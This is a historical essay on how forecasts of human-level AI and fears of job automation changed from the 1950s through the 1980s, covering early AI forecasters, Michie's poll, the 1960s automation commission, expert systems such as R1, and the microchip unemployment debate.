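# How expectations of human-level AI changed from the 1980s to 2026, and how far job automation was once dismissed as science fiction

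## Terms, and what was expected before 1980

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do almost any mental task a person can. Researchers began forecasting its arrival in the 1950s, and several founders of the field thought it was a decade or two away. By the 1980s most researchers avoided the subject, but human-level AI seemed near again once programs that learn from data could converse and write code. The argument over machines and work is older. In the 1960s, and again around 1980, Americans feared that computers and robots would take their jobs, and most economists answered that new work would appear. Many people dismissed as science fiction the stronger idea that machines could do nearly all human work, including the thinking.

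### Claims and definitions

Arguments about machines and jobs tend to confuse claims that need separate evidence. An automatic telephone exchange shows that a machine can connect calls, but it is hardly evidence that machines can do every task. Whether telephone companies will install the exchange depends on its price and on operators' wages. If they do, some operators may lose their jobs, but total employment need not fall, because people make more calls when calls are cheaper and spend what they save on other things. The sociologist Daniel Bell joked in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that without the dial system the industry would need every woman in the United States.

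Bell also cited a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten federal agencies that used computers heavily, which found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years. The agencies moved 77% of those displaced to other posts at the same level, and at most 2%, about thirty people, ended up without a job. Government could absorb them because it was growing. The distinction between what a machine can do and what an employer will pay for was already familiar. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) argued that, as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility than on economics.

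Forecasters have used "human-level" loosely. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) includes one survey about machines that could do most human professions, another about machines that could pass the Turing test (hold a typed conversation like a person's), and a third only about skill in science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Few of the surveys specified whether the machine must also cost no more than a person.

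Two stricter terms come from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists once machines can do every task without human help, and do it both better and at lower cost than people. Full automation of labor is reached when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents put the two decades apart, although the definitions sound almost equivalent. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their dates for either are not forecasts of unemployment.

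A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. "Median forecast" has two meanings. For a group, it is the middle answer. If five researchers answer 1990, 2000, 2020, 2050 and "never", the median is 2020, however extreme the last two answers are. For a single researcher, it is the year by which they give a 50% chance of arrival. A researcher who gives a 10% chance by 2000, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2100 has a median of 2030.

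### The founders' forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, gave a talk he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this larger claim. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage and remarks on how much the two men expected within about ten years, including that a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously.

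In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This became one of the most quoted forecasts in the field, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the surrounding passage changes its meaning. Simon was forecasting which occupations people would hold in the 1980s, and he expected there to be many. He thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough and irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

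Comparative advantage is the principle that people can still find employment where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. Suppose a machine can post 100 ledger entries in an hour or clear two plots of rough ground, while a person can post 10 entries or clear one plot. The machine is better at both, but each plot it clears means 50 fewer ledger entries, compared with 10 fewer when the person clears it. As long as machines are scarce, it therefore makes sense for the person to clear the ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's list of the advantages people still had over machines: the brain as a flexible general problem-solver, the flexible use of senses and hands, and legs that can cross rough terrain.

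Simon was predicting what machines could technically do, and his economics implied that people would remain the cheaper choice for many jobs. This falls short of predicting HLMI, and well short of predicting mass unemployment. The technical prediction was still bold, and it failed, because no such machine existed by 1980. His economic argument held up better, and he later built a formal model on it.

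The mathematician I. J. Good went further, guessing in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. He expected that people could have it design a better machine, that machines would take over all the problems of science, and that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, put the date at 1978 and the cost at roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He listed unemployment among the consequences, caused by cheap robots that the main machines would design. He offered the date "for what it is worth" and allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect around 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen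 years later than his 1962 estimate.

Oliver Selfridge, whose piece follows Good's in the same 1962 volume, also connected the subject with jobs. He called automation and the unemployment it might bring one of the century's pressing problems. He proposed, half-seriously, paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. The quotation that made him notorious appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with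 the general intelligence of an average human being".

Minsky denied saying it in a written rebuttal at the time, and again in an interview published in 1997, where he called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey was ready to explore the Moon for months when, according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that in 1970 he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder, that success would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of him saying so before 1981. The 1967 statement is safer evidence of Minsky's optimism.

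Others of equal standing doubted all this at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 he had argued that the computers of the time were good at long calculations but poor at recognising patterns or exercising judgment, and that they might need to be replaced with a different type of machine. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND, the American research institute. Muehlhauser judges that his criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

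### Michie's poll

Quotations of this kind come from people who chose to publish a forecast, and optimists have more reason to do that. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, made the one early attempt to ask a wider group. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported his 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. The poll asked how many years would pass before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" existed.

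Of those who answered, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 (percentages are rounded). The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

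These numbers are rough. Powell (2023) reports in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* that Michie's questionnaire used a scale from five to fifty years. Grace (2015) suspects in *Michie and overoptimism* that it offered only about five choices, so someone whose real estimate was 35 years may have ticked 50. Nobody asked respondents how confident they were, and Michie called the results samples of subjective opinion.

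The 1972 poll still shows that not all early experts were wildly optimistic. The median wait respondents expected was fifty years, which Grace points out is longer than in nearly all the surveys that other researchers ran between 2005 and 2015. The poll had about sixty respondents, while a large collection of published predictions held only eleven others from before 1980. But by 1972 the field had already had fifteen years of disappointments, and there is no comparable poll from 1960, when Simon and Good were at their boldest. Even in 1972, more than a quarter of respondents expected a machine with adult human intelligence by 1992. The reputation for wild optimism fits some famous founders in the 1950s and 1960s, and a minority of the field after that.

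### The automation scare of the 1960s

These forecasts had little influence on the public argument about jobs. Unemployment in the United States rose gradually from about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953 and stayed high through the following decade, as computers entered factories and offices. In *Confronting Automation*, McGee describes an "automation panic" in the press and the public by the mid-1960s, fed by machines that ran assembly lines, did secretarial work and seemed able to replace even white-collar managers.

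Its best-known document was "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum that a group of writers, academics and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the union of computers with self-regulating machines. The group argued that cybernation broke with all earlier mechanisation. It expected machines to absorb a growing share of resources while displaced workers came to depend on meagre public support, and it took continuing unemployment as proof that the process had begun. Donald Michael, who coined the word, expected disruption of the whole labour market within ten to twenty years, "from executives to menials". In Commentary's *Automation and the State*, the economist Ben Seligman argued that growth would not solve the problem, because output had recently risen by as much as 6% a year and yet the displaced, the young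 and the unskilled had found no new jobs.

Bell's 1965 essay replied to this school. He cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, covering almost half of civilian employment. Sixteen had no likely use for computers in the coming decade, and six could use them only in offices. Computers might control production in the other fourteen, but eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. Bell concluded that a manufacturing economy run by computers with a handful of workers remained "in the realm of science fiction". This is about as direct a dismissal as the period offers, but it applied only to the near-total automation of industry at any early date. Bell accepted that computers were wiping out whole crafts, including typesetting.

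Congress had meanwhile set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to settle the matter. Its fourteen members included Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers. The chairman's introduction to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), acknowledged the fear that machines would eventually eliminate "all but a few jobs". The commission disagreed with both that view and the complacent view that there was no problem.

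Its reasoning began with output per hour of work, the best available measure of technical change. This had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the acceleration came from farming; without it, the postwar figure was 2.5%. Progress had sped up, but without a sharp break from the past. New inventions also spread slowly. In a sample of twenty major innovations, the time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 after the Second World War, and an invention might need another five years to have much effect on the economy. Any invention that would have such an effect by 1976 was therefore probably visible already.

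The commission then separated the displacement of particular workers from the general level of unemployment. If productivity rises by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, with hours unchanged, total output has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. American output had grown by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission blamed this shortfall in demand for the high unemployment. It held that technology determined who lost a job and where, a view best remembered in its phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

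The members still wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, guarantee families a minimum income and provide fourteen years of free education. Reuther and some other members nevertheless complained that the report lacked urgency.

Events supported the commission's diagnosis. Unemployment fell from around 5.0% in August 1964, when Johnson signed the law creating the commission, to 3.8% in February 1966, when its report appeared, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Tax cuts and then spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand, and people who had been considered unemployable found work. But Congress had asked only about the next ten years, and an eighteen-month fall in unemployment could not show what would happen if machines kept improving for fifty years.

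The economist Wassily Leontief made that objection in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, using the example of horses. The United States had about twenty million of them in 1910, all fully employed. Cars, lorries and tractors then replaced them, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs. Leontief argued that the same could "conceivably" happen to people who live by selling their labour, although voters would never allow it, and that the real question was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines. His example exposes a gap in the argument from comparative advantage. There was always some task at which a horse's disadvantage against a tractor was smallest, but nothing guaranteed that the task would earn enough to feed the horse.

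### Lowered hopes

Michie's plans for a conference at Lake Como in 1972 show that AI researchers had noticed the question. Powell found in the archives that Michie's early list of possible threats from machine intelligence began with job displacement. By the time the ten participants met, money was his more immediate worry.

The British government had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he urged moving funds away from "building robots" and towards biomedical and industrial applications, and singled out Michie's work for criticism. On the basis of the report, the government ended support for AI research at all but two British universities. The American government had also cut funding. In 1966 an official committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and the government cancelled its translation projects.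 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, cut its spending on AI in the early 1970s.

These decisions reflected a technical problem that researchers called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying out sequences of actions, with thirty choices at each step, faces about 590 trillion sequences after ten steps. Programs that did well on toy problems therefore stalled on real ones. Michie gave the example of deciding whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Blind search is hopeless on a large board, but a person can see that the task is impossible by noticing that the missing corners have the same colour and that every domino covers one square of each colour. No program could yet find such an insight for itself. Everyday action was a worse problem, because people who have practised it all their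 lives don't notice how difficult it is. Michie wrote that guiding a spacecraft to the Moon and back was much easier for a computer than going down to the tobacconist's.

Researchers did succeed when they supplied the insight by hand. DENDRAL, a Stanford program for identifying chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, used rules about which molecular structures are stable. For one ether, it narrowed more than 11 million possible structures to 22,366, and then to a single answer with one further measurement. It outperformed chemists with doctorates on some classes of compound. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson later recalled that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solvers to expert programs of this kind, partly because general intelligence had proved "very hard".

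Few researchers gave up the long-run goal. McCarthy began a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), by saying that machines would ultimately be capable of any intellectual task humans can do, but he no longer claimed to know when. In 1977 he told a reporter that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he quantified as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He thought it would take between five and 500 years.

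## 1980 to 1987: expert systems and the caution of AI researchers

DENDRAL had outperformed some chemists because its programmers had given it chemists' knowledge. In the early 1980s companies began paying for such programs, which researchers called expert systems. An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers work out with human specialists. The most famous expert system was R1, later renamed XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University began building it in 1978 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer.

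### How R1 worked

Customers could choose among about 420 parts for DEC's VAX computer, and a typical order contained about 90. Some orders included incompatible parts, and others lacked essential ones. DEC's technical editors checked the orders and wrote instructions for assembling each machine. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalled in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that this checking had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

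R1 stores a description of the order and looks for a rule whose conditions match it. Applying the rule changes the description, which may allow another rule to apply. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives the rules for fitting power supplies as an example. Suppose R1 has just put a unibus adaptor, a part that connects other devices to the computer, into a cabinet. There is room for its power supply, but the customer has not ordered one. Simplified, the rules then apply in this order:

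1. If a part in the cabinet needs a power supply and none is available, add one of the right voltage to the order.
2. If the part is a unibus adaptor, and there is a power supply but no regulator of the type it needs, add the regulator to the order.
3. If the part is a unibus adaptor, and there is both a power supply and a regulator, put them in the cabinet.

After the first step, R1 could also apply a more general rule that installs a power supply without a regulator. It avoids this mistake because it applies the more specific rule when both fit.

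R1 had 772 rules in 1980, and on average three others might apply after each one. Trying every sequence would have caused the combinatorial explosion that had stopped earlier programs. A shorter paper by McDermott (1980), also titled *R1*, explains that R1 rarely needed to search, because its rules almost always contained enough knowledge to choose a correct next step. The exception was arranging certain circuit boards in a limited space, which sometimes required trying several sequences.

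In late 1979 six specialists examined R1's work on fifty orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found twelve errors in its knowledge. After McDermott's team corrected the rules, R1 configured all fifty orders properly. Because these orders had exposed the errors, the result did not show how often R1 would fail on new ones. Its later record was a better measure. By 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

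### Savings and national programmes

Estimates of what R1 saved DEC vary. Middlesex University gives $25 million a year. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's figure of $40 million a year by 1986, and a University of Auckland teaching text says DEC itself claimed roughly that amount. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) estimate that turning the prototype into a DEC product took more than 50 person-years. They had heard that R1 repaid its development cost every few months. The lower savings estimate is consistent with this. If a person-year cost $100,000, fifty would cost $5 million, which savings of $25 million a year would repay in under three months.

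Other companies followed. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. This total includes robots, vision systems and specialised computers as well as expert systems.

Governments also spent heavily. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium meant to keep the United States competitive. Both programmes combined AI with chip design and research on how people use computers. In Britain, the Alvey report led the government to restore the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. In the United States, DARPA started its Strategic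 Computing programme, whose aims included self-driving vehicles and machines that understood continuous speech.

### Why the success did not spread

R1's knowledge had to come from people, and much of it was not written down. McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics from DEC's specialists, read two manuals repeatedly, and wrote a first version that could handle only the simplest orders. He then spent about four months showing its output to specialists. When they found a mistake, he located the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and changed the rule or split it in two. The program's knowledge of the task almost tripled in this period.

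Work on R1 continued after DEC began using it, because new products required new rules. The program grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500 in 1986. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie-Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. Bobrow and colleagues report that DEC almost cancelled the project three times, because the name "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes.

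None of this knowledge helped with any other job. A company that wanted a program to diagnose engine faults had to start again with different specialists. Bobrow and colleagues, who worked on expert systems at Xerox, advised choosing tasks that took a specialist an hour or two. Shorter tasks were often not worth automating, and longer ones usually required too much knowledge. They also advised against tasks that depended on understanding English, complicated spatial relations or people's intentions, and called common sense a "tar pit".

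The programs could also fail without warning when a case fell outside their rules. Mycin, a medical program, linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it could not reason about an illness its rules did not cover. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, says people came to regard expert systems as a failed technology partly because of this brittleness, their cost, and their inability to learn. He adds that the systems often did only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases did little to raise a doctor's productivity, because doctors spend little of their time on diagnosis.

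R1 made DEC's technical editors more productive and, according to Bobrow and colleagues, more satisfied, because it took over the repetitive checking and left them the interesting problems.

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked the field's methods in 1965, had expected difficulties of this sort. He argued that people see what matters in a situation through long familiarity, not by consulting a list of facts and rules, and he doubted that anyone could write that familiarity down. He expanded the argument in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

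R1 partly supports each side. DEC's specialists found it strange even to be asked how much they knew about the constraints on a configuration, as Dreyfus would have predicted. But McDermott turned enough of that knowledge into rules for the program to do the job. However, configuring a computer is a closed task with a fixed list of parts, and most of the tasks that Bobrow and colleagues told companies to avoid are ones where Dreyfus expected rules to fail.

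AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus. Muehlhauser found that those who did often misrepresented his claims, although some histories of the field portray him as misinformed and rightly ignored. Dreyfus contributed to the confusion by often writing that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. This matters for forecasts because the limits of hand-written rules need not apply to a machine that learns. In 1961, McCarthy had made a similar objection to another sceptic, John Pierce, telling him that his picture was static and based on the computers of the day.

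In a weaker argument, the librarian Mortimer Taube claimed in 1961 that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Bobrow and colleagues answered a popular version of this argument in 1986 by pointing out that nobody knows the limits of people on the same kinds of problems. The theorem therefore does not show that people can do something machines cannot.

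### Whether the boom was about human-level AI

Companies were buying narrow programs, and Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about these programs too. The historian Daniel Crevier recalled that in the early 1980s broad artificial intelligence still seemed many years away, while systems that captured a specialist's decisions suddenly seemed close. A 1982 *Fortune* article began by asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. It predicted many more years of work before computer thought rose above "the idiot level". In 1984 the same writer reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

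Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI or something like it. Only three were published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, and they had little to do with expert systems.

The count is incomplete. Contractors had assembled the collection largely from forecasts that were easy to find, and Muehlhauser found several others that it lacked. It also leaves out an essay by Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected a general theory of problem-solving in one to fifty years. He expected machines that understood English and improved themselves five to ten years later, and human-level ability in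 particular fields a few years after that. If "a few" means ten, these intervals give a date between 2001 and 2055. Even with a few more such additions, the collection would contain a small number of forecasts for two decades.

Nils Nilsson's account is harder to fit with Muehlhauser's reading. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he wrote that many AI scientists thought machines were bound to match and then overtake the human mind, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", meaning by 2004 or, at the latest, 2034. He argued in the same article that AI would drastically reduce the need for human work and that people should welcome this.

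Nilsson knew the field well, but he gave no numbers, and "many" could describe a minority. Muehlhauser knows of no survey of experts on the question between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005. Michie's results make Nilsson's remark plausible, since 59% of his respondents had expected adult human intelligence in a machine within fifty years. A count of publications cannot refute the remark, because researchers can believe something without publishing a date for it, and the founders' failed forecasts had given them a good reason not to publish one.

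Muehlhauser is probably right about what excited investors and the press, and Nilsson is probably right that some researchers still expected human-level AI within a lifetime. That expectation had little influence on what they promised their customers.

According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1978 he was giving a range of "five to 500 years", even for household robots. This let him keep believing that intelligent machines would come without committing to a date. He was honestly admitting that he didn't know when, but the range was useless for planning, and almost nothing that happened in his lifetime could have proved it wrong.

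### "The Dark Ages of AI"

In 1984, at the height of the boom, the field's main American conference held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, which also included John McDermott, who built R1.

Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon the Fifth Generation, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said that some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", a phrase that echoed "nuclear winter", then a new theory about the effects of nuclear war. He did not think this or even a milder version was likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves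 and educate the public to prevent it. The expert-system industry did collapse within a few years.

Schank was gloomier. He told the audience about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew and behaved just like that person. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do this yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. Schank did not care what the press or the public believed, but he worried about large companies that had staffed AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed them, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department.

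Schank had also made a failed forecast. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could deliver it all in ten years. He now thought fifty might not be enough. His deeper complaint was that researchers were abandoning the hard problems to build products.

The other panelists were less worried. Ron Ohlander, representing DARPA, expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought a few important successes would sustain funding. When an audience member recalled DARPA's sharp cuts to speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander said there was no chance of a repeat. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk" instead of a winter. He blamed the inflated hopes on a belief that simple designs could do anything if they were large enough, such as systems with 30,000 rules or 50,000 "frames"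 (structured descriptions of typical things and situations). He also recalled that AI researchers had talked only five years earlier about how they would "clone" the human mind, which supports Nilsson's account of what his colleagues believed.

John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the field, as long as some systems proved useful. Yet when someone asked for successes other than R1, he named several programs but could not say how much most of them were used or what they saved. He had met people with "a science fiction view of the world" who thought computers could already do almost anything. But when he asked how AI might help in their own work, none of them seemed to think a computer could soon replace them.

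Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had just come from an annual seminar on AI that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov ran in New York State. The people he met there barely distinguished AI from computers in general. They had high hopes, especially for education, and equally strong fears. Waldrop called one of these fears the "Frankenstein Anxiety", meaning the fear of becoming superfluous and losing one's job. Like John McDermott, he found that people expected a lot from AI in general but little from specific applications, and he repeatedly had to raise their expectations of what a teaching machine might do.

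People who attend a seminar with Asimov are not a random sample of the public, but Bobrow and colleagues found the same mixture in 1986, when they wrote that public opinion about AI ranged from "It will never work" to "It might cost me my job!" Waldrop told the researchers not to dismiss the second reaction as neurotic. He also told them not to blame robots for job losses, since they were designing the robots' vision themselves. He expected expert systems to put people out of work, "at least temporarily", and asked them to take a position on it as a field.

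## 1978 to 1987: the fear of computers taking jobs, and the economists' answer

By 1984, when Waldrop told AI researchers to take people's fear for their jobs seriously, that fear had been a political issue in Western Europe for six years. The microprocessor, a silicon chip that contains the working parts of a computer, had caused it, and most of the argument had little to do with AI.

### The microchip scare

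On 31 March 1978 the BBC showed Edward Goldwyn's *Now the Chips are Down*, a documentary followed by a studio debate. The programme listing described a machine that read aloud, a driverless tractor, and a production line and a warehouse without workers, and called them "Science-fiction fantasies that have already arrived!" According to the listing, a chip costing less than £5 could do the work of a giant computer of a few years earlier and would "cost millions of jobs", and the BBC asked why nobody was talking about it.

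Most of the film's examples were ordinary. It showed supermarket tills that let managers check cashiers' speed and mistakes, word processors that stored standard paragraphs for secretaries, and an automated car line at Fiat. It also showed the EMI body scanner as an example of a new industry that chips had made possible.

TPEA, a British association for technology in education, credits the film with making the government ask how well prepared the country was. Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament, shows that eight weeks after the broadcast a member asked what the government would do about microprocessors that would "eliminate many jobs". In June the Prime Minister, James Callaghan, told his policy staff to coordinate work on the social and employment effects, according to a later answer in Hansard (1978).

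Callaghan gave his own view in a written answer in December (Hansard, 1978). He accepted that the technology would cost jobs, for example on some production lines and in telecommunications, but expected gains from making chips, writing software, exporting new products and raising real incomes. His main argument was that Britain had "no option but to adopt it" if it wanted to compete in trade. He announced a programme of training and promotion costing about £100 million over three years. In February, Hansard (1979) records an official working party's concern about growing union fears of large-scale unemployment, and a minister's reply that nobody could make an accurate forecast.

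The best-known forecast came from Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman of the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, a British white-collar union. Jenkins led the union, and Sherman, its director of research, had taken part in the BBC's studio debate. Their book *The Collapse of Work* (1979) predicted about five million unemployed in Britain. Sources differ on the date. *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada* (Zeman, 1979) gives 1990. *Is a Machine After Your Job?* (Harman) quotes a report by the same union that gives the mid-1990s, and *Chippy* (Paterson, 1979), a review in The Spectator, gives the end of the century. British unemployment peaked at a little over three million in the mid-1980s, so the forecast was wrong for all three dates.

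Jenkins and Sherman favoured adopting the chip because they expected foreign competitors to take British jobs if Britain ignored it. By their figures, as Paterson reports them, Britain would have 5.5 million unemployed if it ignored the technology and 5 million if it embraced it. Their union made the same argument about competition on its posters: "Ignore the chip long enough and your job will go away." Jenkins and Sherman also proposed a much shorter working week, economic planning, and payments to the unemployed equal to average earnings.

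Zeman had reviewed the debate for the Canadian government and found many other forecasts:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Siemens, West Germany (1976) | 40% of office work could disappear |
| Nora and Minc, France (1978) | 30% of bank and insurance staff redundant within ten years |
| University of Warwick, Britain (1978) | 10% unemployment by 1982 |
| Barron and Curnow, Britain (1979) | 16% unemployment by 1990 |
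| Jenkins and Sherman, Britain (1979) | 25% unemployment by 1990 |
| Stonier, Britain (1979) | At most 10% of the population in work within thirty years |

The Warwick forecast was about right, but it is poor evidence that chips were responsible, because Britain had just gone through a deep recession. By 1990 unemployment was down to around 7%. Zeman thought the whole debate rested on weak evidence. Writers close to the unions stressed the job losses, those close to management played them down, and few answered each other.

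The fear also varied widely between countries. Zeman found "near panic" in Western Europe and none in Japan, which was a net exporter of microelectronics and where large firms offered their core workers jobs for life. There was little debate in the United States, which Zeman attributed partly to American strength in the industry and partly to the lasting authority of the 1966 commission on automation. Europeans seem to have feared losing trade as well as the machines themselves, because if people had been reacting only to what chips could do, the Japanese and the Americans should have been as frightened as the British.

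### The fixed amount of work

Economists had a standard reply to forecasts of this kind. They said that subtracting the number of jobs a machine can do from total employment commits the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the economy has only a fixed amount of work to be done.

Suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a chair. If people buy no more chairs than before, half the chair-makers lose their jobs. If the lower price raises sales by 50%, a quarter lose their jobs, and if sales double, none do. Customers may also spend what they save on other things, as they may when telephone calls become cheaper.

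Hardcastle, a Marxist critic of *The Collapse of Work*, found the same mistake in the work of a fellow Marxist, Friedrich Engels. Engels had expected British unemployment, then about 10%, to keep rising because he thought the market could not grow fast enough, but a few years later it was 2%. By Hardcastle's count, British output had grown about fivefold since 1886 and the number of jobs had doubled. On these figures, output per job grew about two and a half times as large. Someone in 1886 who foresaw that rise but assumed output would stay the same would have predicted the loss of 60% of all jobs.

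Newer evidence pointed the same way. Studies of French banking, insurance and accounting, which Zeman summarises, found that employment grew between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, although only about half as fast as the volume of services. Swedish statisticians had forecast losses of office jobs, but the number of office workers kept increasing. Researchers had also measured the effect in Bell's old example, the telephone exchange. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) describes a study of Bell Canada between 1952 and 1972, when callers began dialling long-distance numbers themselves. The company needed less labour per call, especially unskilled labour, but calls increased so much that employment grew in all four occupations the study covered.

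The economists' reply shows that the amount of work is not fixed, but it doesn't show that work will grow fast enough. A study of several American industries between 1972 and 1978, in the same National Academies review, found that computers first reduced the number of clerks and managers. Hiring picked up a few years later, but generally not enough to make up the losses within those industries. The people hired later were not necessarily those who had lost their jobs.

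### Leontief and Duchin's estimate

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, did not think the standard reply was enough. In 1966 he had written that people could "conceivably" go the way of horses. By 1983 he was more definite, writing that the role of people as the most important factor of production was bound to shrink, as the role of horses in farming had.

Leontief and Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University, also tried to estimate how automation would affect employment by 2000. They used input-output analysis, the method for which he had won his prize. An input-output model is a table showing how much each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its product. A second table shows how many workers of each occupation the industry needs per unit. The economist starts with the goods that households, government and investors will want, works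 backwards to everything industries must produce to supply them, and adds up the labour required.

An invented example shows why this is better than looking at one factory. Suppose a year's output of cars takes 100 workers in the car plant and 50 in the steelworks. Robots then cut the car plant's workforce to 60, but building and maintaining the robots takes 20 workers. The plant has lost 40% of its jobs, while the economy needs about 13% fewer workers to make the same cars (130 instead of 150).

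Leontief and Duchin compared a future without further automation after 1980 with others in which computers, robots and office machines spread at different speeds. They found that with intensive automation, producing the same goods in 2000 would take about 10% less labour than without it. Clerical workers would make up a much smaller share of the workforce and professionals a larger one. Factory workers would roughly keep their share, because demand for new equipment would at first offset the jobs lost to robots.

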